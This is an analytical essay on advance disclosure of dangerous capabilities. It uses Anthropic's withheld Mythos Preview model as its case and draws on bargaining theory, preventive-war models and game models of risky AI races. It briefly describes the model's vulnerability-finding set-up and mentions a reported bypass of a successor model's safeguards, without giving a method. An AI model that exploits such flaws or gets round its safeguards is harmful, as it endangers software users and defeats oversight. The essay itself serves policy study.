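# Advance disclosure of dangerous capabilities and its effect on governments and rivals

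## What advance disclosure is and what it could change

Advance disclosure means telling others about a dangerous capability before they discover it and before anyone uses or releases it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did this with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to release the model generally and would give access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix the software first.

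A capability here is something people can get a weapon, a technology or an AI system to do, even if no one has done it yet. States with secret weapons have long had to choose whether to disclose them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, now face the same choice and can largely make it as they see fit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on its model Mythos Preview, states in a footnote that the company's own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

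Those who disclose a capability usually hope to change what someone else does. They may want a software firm to patch its products, for example, or an enemy to call off an attack. Disclosure may not have that effect, and rivals can learn from it what to build.

### Four questions about any disclosure

A company's blog post and a nuclear test are both disclosures, but they have little else in common. Comparing them requires knowing at least whom the capability's holder told, what it told them, how, and how early.

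The audience may be the home government (the one with legal authority over the developer), an ally, a rival state, a rival developer or the public. A home government can pass laws or take control of the technology, while a rival developer may be able to copy it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic briefed senior US officials before its announcement. Google, which builds competing models, was among the launch partners, and OpenAI was not. Anthropic then published the announcement on the open web, where anyone could read it. On the same page, it urged defenders to hurry and argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology", so both bank security teams and officials in Beijing could read that argument.

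A disclosure can affect people within the same government differently. In *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study for the US Air Force, Lewis (1989) warned that a technical revelation mostly impresses specialists low in the enemy's hierarchy. Its meaning may weaken or become distorted before it reaches the leaders who make decisions.

A holder can disclose that the capability exists, how strong it is, how it works, or when it will arrive, and it can disclose one of these without the others. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, pointed out that a navy can convince foreigners that it can hit ships at a given range while keeping the missile's technical data secret. Anthropic tried something similar with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the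 model had turned flaws in Firefox into working attack code 181 times, while its predecessor had done so twice in several hundred attempts. But more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the researchers withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of them. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the string and check that the author had that exact text on the earlier date. Until then, Carlini and colleagues conceded, some of their claims were hard to verify.

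Means of disclosure range from private briefings through publication to demonstration, which means showing the capability at work. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a study of American strategy towards China and Russia, adds parades, flyovers, arms shows, displays staged for satellites and "leaks" to the press. The choice matters most for clandestine capabilities, meaning military capabilities that lose much of their value once an adversary knows of them. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), a holder that keeps such a capability secret deters nobody with it. If the holder merely tells its adversary "we can find your submarines", the adversary will probably not believe it, and if the holder proves the claim, it may reveal enough for the adversary to fix the weakness. Mahnken suggests that the United States might sometimes hint at capabilities that do not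 exist, and a rival that knows of such practices has good reason to doubt claims about real ones.

Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the announcement, and many partners had worked with it for several weeks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for US policy, would formalize this kind of head start. A coordinator inside the government would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the important ones to agencies and companies able to act, giving them as much time as possible before the news became public. The holder of a capability cannot always choose when that happens. In late March, security researchers found unpublished Anthropic files in an unsecured store, including a draft post about the model, and the company had to confirm the model's existence earlier than planned.

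### What others may do once they know

Eight kinds of response recur in theory or in practice.

- Disbelief: the day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, wrote that to a certain degree "we were played".
- Defence: by early June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).
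- Restraint: later that month another AI developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* recounts.
- Negotiation: the same developer was working out with the administration a repeatable process for future releases.
- Imitation, in which a rival builds the same capability after learning that it exists: the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the first American ones.
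- Countermeasure, a step that reduces the value of a capability: when a spy ring told Moscow how well the US Navy could track its missile submarines, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability.
- Preventive attack, the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a capability: *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may strike because it fears what its rival would do with a decisive advantage in AI.
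- Government control: on June 12, 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals, as Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) reported.

Whether a response counts as success depends on what the holder of the capability wanted. Someone who warns software makers about a flaw wants it patched, but an intelligence agency that meant to exploit the flaw can no longer do so once the patch is applied. Different audiences also respond differently to the same news. A month after the Mythos announcement, the White House was weighing rules for the release of new models, while many security specialists thought the public alarm was exaggerated, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

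Disclosure sometimes changes nothing. Lewis thought this was a serious possibility when a government reveals a secret weapon to halt a crisis. He argued that nations mostly get into crises for political reasons, and that a leader who feels bound to act may go ahead even after learning that the military balance is worse than he had believed. Lewis saw somewhat more promise in occasional revelations in calmer times. An enemy whose planners have been wrong a few times may start to worry about what else they have missed and become a little more cautious in general. This effect is modest and inherently hard to detect.

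### Information hazards

A disclosure can do harm even if it is true. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several ways the information can travel, and three of them bear directly on what a holder of a dangerous capability should say.

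A data hazard is the danger of revealing a method through specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from the general idea alone. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared developer, who can work out the details, and demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it. An attention hazard can exist even when the idea and the data are already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and experts who hold conferences on one particular threat shorten that search.

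Withholding the method therefore deals with only part of the problem. Anthropic's hashes protected the unpatched flaws, but anyone who read the announcement still learned that an AI model could find thousands of them. Carlini and colleagues added that nobody had trained the model specifically to do this, and that the skill had come with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They also described their set-up, in which many copies of the model each examined a different file after a prompt that essentially asked them to find a vulnerability. This information is useful to a rival developer because it suggests that ordinary work on better coding models leads to the same skill. A laboratory already far along in that work would have learned little beyond how its progress compared with Anthropic's.

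Staying silent can also be risky. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to conceal a secret may infer that it is valuable and invest more in discovering it. He also did not claim that information hazards usually outweigh the benefits of openness. He catalogued the harms without assessing how common or serious they are, so the holder of a secret can use his categories to identify possible harms but not to decide whether to disclose it.

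### Why cause is hard to establish

When a state reveals a new weapon and its rival then backs down or starts building one too, there are several reasons why it is difficult to tell whether the revelation caused the response.

Holders of secret capabilities choose which ones to disclose. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article on peacetime military competition, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it could be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt. Their earlier essay has examples of both disclosure and concealment. In 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the airliner it had shot down. The interception technique was nothing special, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to be slow to change their habits. By contrast, the United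 States never signalled CANOPY WING, an alleged programme to interfere with Soviet military command systems, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. If past disclosures seem to have done little damage, that is partly because governments kept the riskier secrets, so we can't conclude that disclosing those would have done equally little.

CANOPY WING illustrates a second difficulty, which is that rivals can learn about a capability through spies, defectors or observant engineers even if nobody discloses it. The account of the programme comes from East German intelligence sources, and the Soviets may have closed the gap in the mid-1980s. A historian who uses public announcements to sort capabilities into "disclosed" and "secret" will misclassify cases like this one. It would also be a mistake to credit a private warning with changing a rival's behaviour if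 the rival already knew about the capability.

Rivals also hide their reactions. Lewis notes that Stalin pretended to be unimpressed by the American atomic bomb until he had his own, so anyone judging by his public manner would have concluded that the disclosure had no effect. Finding out what a rival really thought requires reading its internal papers, which usually means waiting decades for an archive to open, if it ever does. Governments deciding whether to disclose a capability have much the same problem. Lewis argued that a state generally knows what it will lose by revealing a secret but remains very uncertain about the effect on the adversary. Mahnken thought in 2020 that the United States understood China and Russia less well than it had understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

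Even with perfect archives, nobody could observe what would have happened without disclosure. For example, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how, and in 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat stealth. Green and Long conclude from this only that the partial revelation "may have bolstered deterrence". They are right to be cautious, since there was no war before the revelation or after it.

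The directive of June 2026 suggests that disclosure to one's own government can also bring trouble, even in a country with a free press. The Commerce Department took control of Anthropic's models after another company reported getting round the safeguards on Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview model. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026). A separate, single-source report pointed to fears that a group linked to China had gained access. The directive came in an unpublished letter, and most of what outsiders knew was second-hand, often from people with a stake in the story. Anthropic and the administration had also been in open conflict since February over military use of its models. By July 1 the department had given permission to bring the models back, according to *US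 to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic's April warning may well have primed officials to react strongly, but they might equally have reacted the same way to the safeguard failure without it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theorists work around the closed files by assuming what each side knows and wants, then working out what each would do. Their models can show that an argument is consistent and which assumptions it depends on. In the games in *Demonstrating Restraint*, for example, the danger comes from a rival that cannot tell whether the leading state would use its advantage aggressively. News of the leading state's growing strength may therefore not reassure anyone unless it comes with credible information about that state's intentions. Models like these cannot show how often real governments resemble the players.

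Experiments, including some war games and surveys, can supply the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, give a disclosure to only one, and attribute the average difference between the groups to the disclosure. The weakness is that volunteers working from a briefing sheet may not respond as a defence minister would, and few scenarios reproduce the bureaucracy that Lewis worried about.

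Statistical studies draw on many real decisions about secrecy and publication, most of them about ordinary inventions. They are most reliable when a change in the law or some other event outside the holder's control determined what became public, because the holder's own choice then doesn't distort the comparison. They provide the best evidence on imitation but are less useful for studying deterrence or preventive attack, where cases are few and each is different.

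Historical cases most closely resemble the situation in question because they involve real weapons and real rivals, and sometimes records from both sides are available. With good archives, a historian can establish who knew what and when, and whether anyone mentioned the disclosure when deciding what to do next. Mahnken still listed in-depth case studies of selective disclosure as future work, and Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses historical cases and formal models to study when states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis. However, there are few cases, and the best-known ones drew attention because something dramatic followed.

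The record of AI disclosures is the only direct evidence about AI, and it is short. Before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the last time a major developer judged a system too dangerous for the public was in 2019, when OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. The record is also lopsided, because the reactions of American officials, banks and software firms reach the press within days, while those of rival states mostly do not.

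## Bargaining theory on revealing or hiding a weapon

Political scientists often treat a dispute between two states as a negotiation in which either side can walk away and fight. The terms each state will accept depend on how it expects the fight to go, and a state that does not know about its rival's secret weapon will misjudge this. Bargaining theory helps work out how that mistake harms both sides and when the owner would do better to reveal the weapon.

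Wars are costly and both sides know this beforehand, so they would have done better to agree at the start on whatever division of territory or influence the war produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they fight instead. He pictured two players who can share $100 if they agree on a split, or can each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Political scientists call this set of deals the bargaining range.

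More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be the probability that state A wins a war, and let cA and cB be the costs to A and B on the same scale. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. Since both costs are positive, there are always some divisions that both sides prefer to war. The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought that states could usually divide it by paying each other or by linking one issue to another.

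The room for a deal can disappear when the two sides expect different outcomes. If both players are certain of winning the $100, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both that much. Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same facts would reach the same estimate. If they disagree about who would win, at least one must know something the other does not.

### A secret weapon in numbers

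Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, and a war would take 0.1 from each of them, whoever wins. B thinks A would win with probability 0.5, but A has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 0.8. B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.6. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it turns down 0.6. They fight, and the war destroys 0.2 of value that they could have shared.

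Now suppose that A reveals the weapon before the negotiation and B believes it. B develops countermeasures, which cut A's chance of winning to p. The two sides now agree on A's chance of winning a war and can settle on any share for A between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1. If they split the gains from peace evenly, A gets p, so A benefits from revealing the weapon only if p exceeds 0.7. This means the countermeasures must remove less than a third of the 0.3 that the weapon added to A's chances. At p = 0.75, A receives 0.75 and B receives 0.25, compared with an expected 0.7 and 0.1 from war. At p = 0.6, disclosure would still help B, but A would do better to hide the weapon and fight.

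The threshold depends on the cost of war and on each side's bargaining power. If war cost each side 0.12, A would gain from revealing the weapon at any p above 0.68. If A could dictate the terms, it would get p + 0.1 and would gain from revealing the weapon at any p above 0.6. If B could dictate them, A would get only p − 0.1 and would never gain, because even if B could not counter the weapon, A would get no more than the 0.7 it expects from fighting.

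A and B can still settle if the hidden advantage is small. If the weapon raised A's chance of winning only to 0.65, fighting would be worth 0.55 to A. B would concede up to 0.6, so they could reach a deal without A revealing anything. With these costs, a hidden advantage rules out a deal only if it is larger than 0.2, the combined cost of the war.

The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A's behaviour. A real government might wonder why its rival turned down a decent offer, and Fearon noted that rational leaders should distrust their own estimates because they cannot know what the other side is hiding. But a bluffing state would turn down the offer too, so B can infer little from the refusal.

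### Why the owner may stay silent

One obstacle to disclosure is that rivals may not believe it. Fearon analysed the case in which a state can announce anything without penalty. If a stern warning brought better terms, weak and strong states alike would issue it, so the listener would learn nothing from it and make the same demand as before. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

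A warning is more credible if a weak state would not dare to make it. A government can make its warning more credible by mobilising troops, signing an alliance or committing itself in public so firmly that backing down would hurt it at home. But these steps can also make war more likely.

The other obstacle is that disclosing a weapon or plan makes it less effective. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its largely untested army had improved. Its chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Russians refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan would not dare to fight. Almost all historians who have examined the case carefully think that Japan would have accepted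 a compromise, but it had no good way to correct the Russians' mistake. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances of winning. Fearon called it plausible that this motive for concealment causes some wars, but he acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out the theory.

Disbelief may be the easier obstacle to overcome. Lindsey (2015) observed in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to prove their strength without giving up much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria. If proof is often this easy, a state that hides a weapon is more likely to be trying to preserve the weapon's military value, and p captures the loss of that value in the example.

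States may also have reasons to create the uncertainty themselves. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, studied models in which two states start with no secrets, decide how much to arm and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If B felt sure how heavily A had armed and offered terms to match, A could secretly spend less on weapons and still get the same terms. B would anticipate this and stop relying on its estimate.

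This makes secrecy harder to overcome than a simple failure to communicate. More open talks between rivals may also lead some governments to arm more, because arming is less dangerous if they can count on talks to clear up misunderstandings before they lead to war.

### Revealing a weapon in peacetime

Most writing on secret weapons concerns wars and crises, when surprise is most valuable. Green and Long argue that long periods of peaceful rivalry can favor disclosure. The military value of a secret depends on a war that may never come, while known strength can influence adversaries, allies and undecided countries for years.

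Green and Long's two conditions for disclosure, that the holder could duplicate the capability and that the adversary would struggle to counter it, both keep p high in the worked example. If A has another way to do the same job, its chance of winning hardly falls when B counters the revealed weapon. A's chance also stays high if B's armed forces are slow to change. Green and Long tested the theory on American efforts to track Soviet submarines and found that it held, but a single long case about one kind of capability can't show how well the theory works for others.

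A rival can also respond by imitating the weapon. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated the risk that a revealed technology will spread in *Correspondence*, and Green and Long took part. Imitation can hurt even a state that meets both conditions for disclosure. If B develops countermeasures, A can switch to a substitute weapon, but the substitute does not protect A from B's copy of the first one. Third countries may also copy it, and a two-player calculation leaves them out. Green and Long's second condition covers part of the problem, because a military that is slow to adopt countermeasures may also be slow to build new weapons. But an air force that resists changing its radio procedures might still readily adopt a new missile.

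Hiding a weapon also has drawbacks, because rivals may underrate what they haven't seen. Montgomery (2019) argues in *Signals of strength* that demonstrations serve to make military power itself believable, whereas scholars had mostly explained them as bids for prestige or ways to communicate resolve. Holmes makes a similar point with a formula from Henry Kissinger, who defined deterrence as capability multiplied by will and by the opponent's belief in both.

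A display can still mislead its audience. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because their missiles, guns and antennae crowded the upper decks. American ships had better weapons but looked unimpressive because those weapons were in silos inside the hull. A government that wants to correct a rival's estimate of its strength therefore has to consider what the rival will notice, which may have little to do with what its own engineers value.

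Holmes points out that crews who can't practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may use it poorly in battle, and that the weapon may not work at all. The worked example leaves this problem out. If A has never tested its secret weapon properly, its own figure of 0.8 could be too high, and A might reject a good offer and start a war relying on a weapon that fails.

Secrecy also hinders planning. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many participants lack clearance for the most secret programmes. The organisers can tell them only that certain capabilities exist and will work, which one wargamer compared to "magic pixie dust". Very few officials see all the secret American and foreign capabilities, and those who do are usually too senior and busy to study how to use them together. The people deciding whether to reveal a capability may therefore know little about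 what else their government could use in its place.

A state that reveals a weapon can sometimes benefit from its rivals' countermeasures. Mahnken suggests disclosing some capabilities, preferably giving only an incomplete picture, to provoke competitors into spending on defences. They then have less money for other weapons. In the example, A might value this extra cost to B even if p fell below 0.7. The tactic depends on predicting how a rival will spend its money, and a rival that guessed well could end up with a useful defence.

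### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

A crisis leaves less time for countermeasures, but it also gives a government less time to make itself understood. Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built a formal model of this situation. An aggressor and a defender compete over something neither will share, and neither knows exactly how strong the other is. The researchers identified three reasons to reveal a secret capability.

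"Reveal to substitute" means showing a new weapon instead of using force or massing troops. It makes sense when one state is much stronger than its rival believes and can make the rival recalculate. The rival's intelligence services also have to notice the display and interpret it correctly, so Jensen and colleagues recommend accompanying it with diplomacy and other messages. The worked example suggests why the gap has to be large. If the hidden advantage is small, the two sides can usually reach a deal anyway, so the stronger side would gain little by giving up its secret.

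"Reveal to reduce risk" applies when the two states are about equally strong and one is gambling. A leader who expects to lose ground at home or abroad may accept risks he would otherwise avoid. In a blockade of Taiwan, for example, the United States might show a hidden technology rather than send more aircraft carriers, hoping to give Chinese leaders a reason to pause without provoking them further. This approach requires knowing what motivates the other side's leaders. A leader gambling because of trouble at home might not be swayed by better information about the military balance, which was also Lewis's concern about revealing capabilities during a crisis.

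"Reveal to compensate" concerns a state that has performed badly in another war. Writing in 2024, Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States would, because Russia's setbacks in Ukraine had led NATO governments to lower their estimates of its power. The same reasoning could sometimes lead China to hide its weapons. Chinese leaders would have little need to frighten Washington with a new weapon if they concluded from the fighting in the Red Sea that American forces struggled against missiles and drones, but more reason to reveal one if they saw those forces shoot the missiles down easily.

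The report describes its model in words, without equations, so readers can't check how much each conclusion depends on a particular assumption. Its illustrations from Taiwan and the South China Sea are scenarios and don't test the theory. Jensen and colleagues also mention political scientist Robert Axelrod's older view that a new military technology is most valuable when its owner saves it for war. The two views differ mainly on how much displaying the technology before a war could achieve, and the model can't settle that without evidence of how leaders react.

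### When the news invites an attack

In the cases discussed so far, the weapon already exists. News that a rival will have a powerful weapon next year can have the opposite effect, because there is still time to stop the rival from getting it.

Fearon explained preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later want to break. Suppose that A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year for ten years, and that the winner of a war takes the whole prize in every remaining year. Each side loses 1 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.5 this year and will rise to 0.8 next year, when its new weapon enters service. If B fights now, it can expect half of 10, minus the 1 it loses by fighting, or 4.

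If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first year. From the second year on, A can push B down to what B would get by fighting the stronger A over the nine remaining years, which is 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. Waiting therefore brings B at most 1.8, so B attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 0.45 every year, or 4.5 in total, but B knows that nobody could force A to honour it once the weapon was ready.

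Fearon's own version has no final year. In it, p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, cB is the harm a war would do to B, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts relative to the present one. B attacks when δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)², which means it expects to lose a lot of power relative to the harm a war would do to it. B wants to avoid the poor peace it would have to accept from a stronger A, and it may attack even if it doesn't fear a later invasion. Neither side is misinformed, so better information about the military balance cannot remove this motive.

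Disclosure could therefore help to prevent a war or help to cause one, depending on its timing. If B first learns of the weapon in the second year, when it is already in service, B's best choice is to accept A's terms. If B learns of it in the first year, while it is still in development, B has reason to attack. Fearon thought a rising state might avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or handing some of it over, but a government that has just made a breakthrough may not want to do either.

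Weapons that favour whoever strikes first create a related danger. Fearon showed that a bargain can collapse if a state is much more likely to win by attacking first than by waiting to be attacked. With war costs of 0.1 for each side, this happens once the difference in the state's chance of winning exceeds 0.2. A state that reveals such a weapon also reveals a strong temptation to use it, and its rival may attack first. Fearon doubted that this alone had caused many wars, since states have often been at peace for years with the same weapons they later used against each other.

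In his model of preventive war, A's growing strength is a given, but a state chooses whether to build a weapon. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises joint work with Alexandre Debs on this difference. If rivals could see every decision to arm, a state considering a weapon that would greatly shift the balance of power would expect an attack and would not start building it, so peace would hold. Preventive war over such weapons therefore requires uncertainty about whether the other state has begun.

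The conclusion is less reassuring when rivals see only part of what a state is doing. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that works on nuclear weapons while another watches its progress imperfectly. Unless they reach an agreement, the observer waits until the bomb seems close and then attacks. Because progress and intelligence both depend partly on luck, the first state sometimes gets the bomb before the observer notices, and the observer sometimes attacks a programme that was not close to a bomb. Bas and Coe reported that the historical record fits the model, and that a programme's progress and foreign estimates of it explain how most such confrontations went.

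They also found that better monitoring may encourage states to pursue nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that an observer with good intelligence can safely wait longer before attacking, which makes the early years of a programme less dangerous for the state running it. Debs and Monteiro's result concerns perfect transparency, which real intelligence services don't provide, and moving from poor to better monitoring may not make anyone safer.

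Concealment can be risky too. Before the 2003 war, Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors even though Iraq's pursuit of weapons of mass destruction was limited. He had reason to fear that inspectors would expose details of his forces that enemies could use. But hiding his weakness made Iraq look like a state whose power was about to grow.

### Sabotage in a race for advanced AI

The essay *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?*, published on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It argues that hidden information and commitment problems both add significantly to the risk of war before one state succeeds, and that commitment is the larger problem. The reasoning follows the ten-year example. If superintelligence made A certain to win any later war, B could expect nothing after the first year and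 could put little trust in any promise A made today.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were more hopeful in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres, and that this prospect could deter such a bid. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would probably lose much less through sabotage than through war, which makes the threat easier to believe. Sabotage might also achieve less, since a developer with copies of its work could repair the damage and start again.

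Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome depends on rivals seeing the decision to build, but progress in AI is hard to observe. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but can't show what the computers inside are doing, and a better training method may leave no visible trace. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in use for weeks before announcing it. If rivals can't see the decision to build, a state may hope to finish unnoticed, and a nervous rival may attack a project that was never close to success.

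Rivals have other sources of information, including spies, talkative employees and chip purchases. They may not need certainty either, since a government might disrupt a training run on evidence too weak to justify bombing a reactor. But acting on weaker evidence makes mistakes more likely. There may also be no clear decision to deter, because companies pursue the general improvements behind Mythos Preview's hacking skill for ordinary commercial reasons. A government threatening to sabotage dangerous AI would then have to threaten much of the industry, or wait until somebody noticed that a model had become dangerous.

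The theory gives developers a reason not to disclose their progress in advance. A leading state that expects sabotage would rather wait to announce a breakthrough until it is secure, and its rivals, knowing this, would have reason to doubt any earlier statement that the work was going slowly. Disclosure would calm them only if they could check it, and the access needed to check it could also show them what to copy or where to strike.

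## Game models of races to build a risky technology

In bargaining models, a new weapon is dangerous because states may fight over it. Several researchers have also modelled races to build a technology that can cause a disaster by accident if its builders are careless. In these models, each side can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but an accident harms everyone. Disclosure matters because how much safety a side will give up depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is.

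### A race that the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race to build the first powerful AI. Each side has a research capability, a number for how good it is at building the technology. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its performance is its research capability minus s. The side with the highest performance builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

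A side receives 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much a side loses when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 a side doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two sides, both know each other's research capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the laggard could then overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is the probability that its project would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back if

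(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the laggard from overtaking it, which is Δ/e, capped at 1.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to the laggard, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.15. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose full safety without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it.

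Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when the sides know less. They assumed that each side's research capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill affects the outcome more than cutting corners does.

If neither of two sides knows even its own research capability, both choose the same safety level, s. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a side's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The reduction also makes the project more likely to fail if that side wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2 because it wins half the time. These effects balance at s = μ/(2e), again capped at 1. If each side knows only its own research capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), also capped at 1, so the least capable sides take the greatest risks.

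With two sides and enmity of 0.5, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Range of research capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each side knows only its own | Both sides know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Public information is safer than private information in the first row and more dangerous in the second. When each side knows only its own strength, a reckless winner is likely only if both sides are weak, and that combination quickly becomes rarer as μ grows. When both strengths are public, the winner is reckless whenever the two sides are close in strength, which remains fairly common.

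In the model, a race is at least as safe when developers know nobody's capabilities, including their own, as when they know only their own or everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues called the general pattern a "curse of too much information". But a government can hardly keep developers ignorant of their own capabilities, so the practical question is usually whether developers should reveal them to each other.

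### Adding luck to the race

Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier set-up but allowed the weaker performer to win sometimes. Two states, i and j, have research capabilities x between 0 and μ. Each chooses a safety level s, which leaves it with performance k = x − s. State i then wins with probability

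P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)].

This is a logistic contest function. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 both states are equally likely to win, and as m becomes very large the better performer is certain to win, as in the 2013 model. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 88% of the time at m = 10.

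State i chooses its safety level to maximise

sᵢ × P(i wins) + (1 − e) × sⱼ × P(j wins).

The first part is the chance that it wins and its project works. The second is the chance that its rival does so, multiplied by the value it places on the rival's success.

Emery-Xu and colleagues solved the model for three kinds of information. When research capabilities are unknown even to their owners, both states choose

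s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]),

where F(c) is the probability that a state's research capability, adjusted for luck, is at most c. When capabilities are private, a state with research capability x chooses

s(x) = ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ,

with the integral running from minus infinity to x. Safety has a maximum of 1 in both cases. As luck disappears, the formulas turn into μ/(2e) and x/(1 + e), the results of the 2013 model.

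When capabilities are public, each state's choice depends on the gap between them. There is no general formula, but the case of two equally capable states is easy to solve. If one state reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, and the lost safety lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me), and if that number exceeds 1, both states choose full safety. With enmity of 0.9, they choose full safety until m reaches about 2.2. At m = 10, they choose a safety level of only 0.22, and the chance of disaster is 78%.

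A wide gap in research capability changes this result greatly. With the same enmity and decisiveness but a gap of 1, a numerical solution has the leader choosing a safety level of about 0.99 and the laggard 0.21. The laggard still takes a large risk, but it wins only about a tenth of the time, so the overall chance of disaster is around 9%.

### Why decisiveness matters

Public information therefore has two opposing effects. Rivals that discover a large gap between them compete less, and the leader can be more careful. Rivals that discover they are close may both give up most of their precautions. Both effects are weaker when capabilities are private, because each state can base its choice only on its own strength. A weak state may take fewer precautions because it fears being behind, even if its rival is just as weak.

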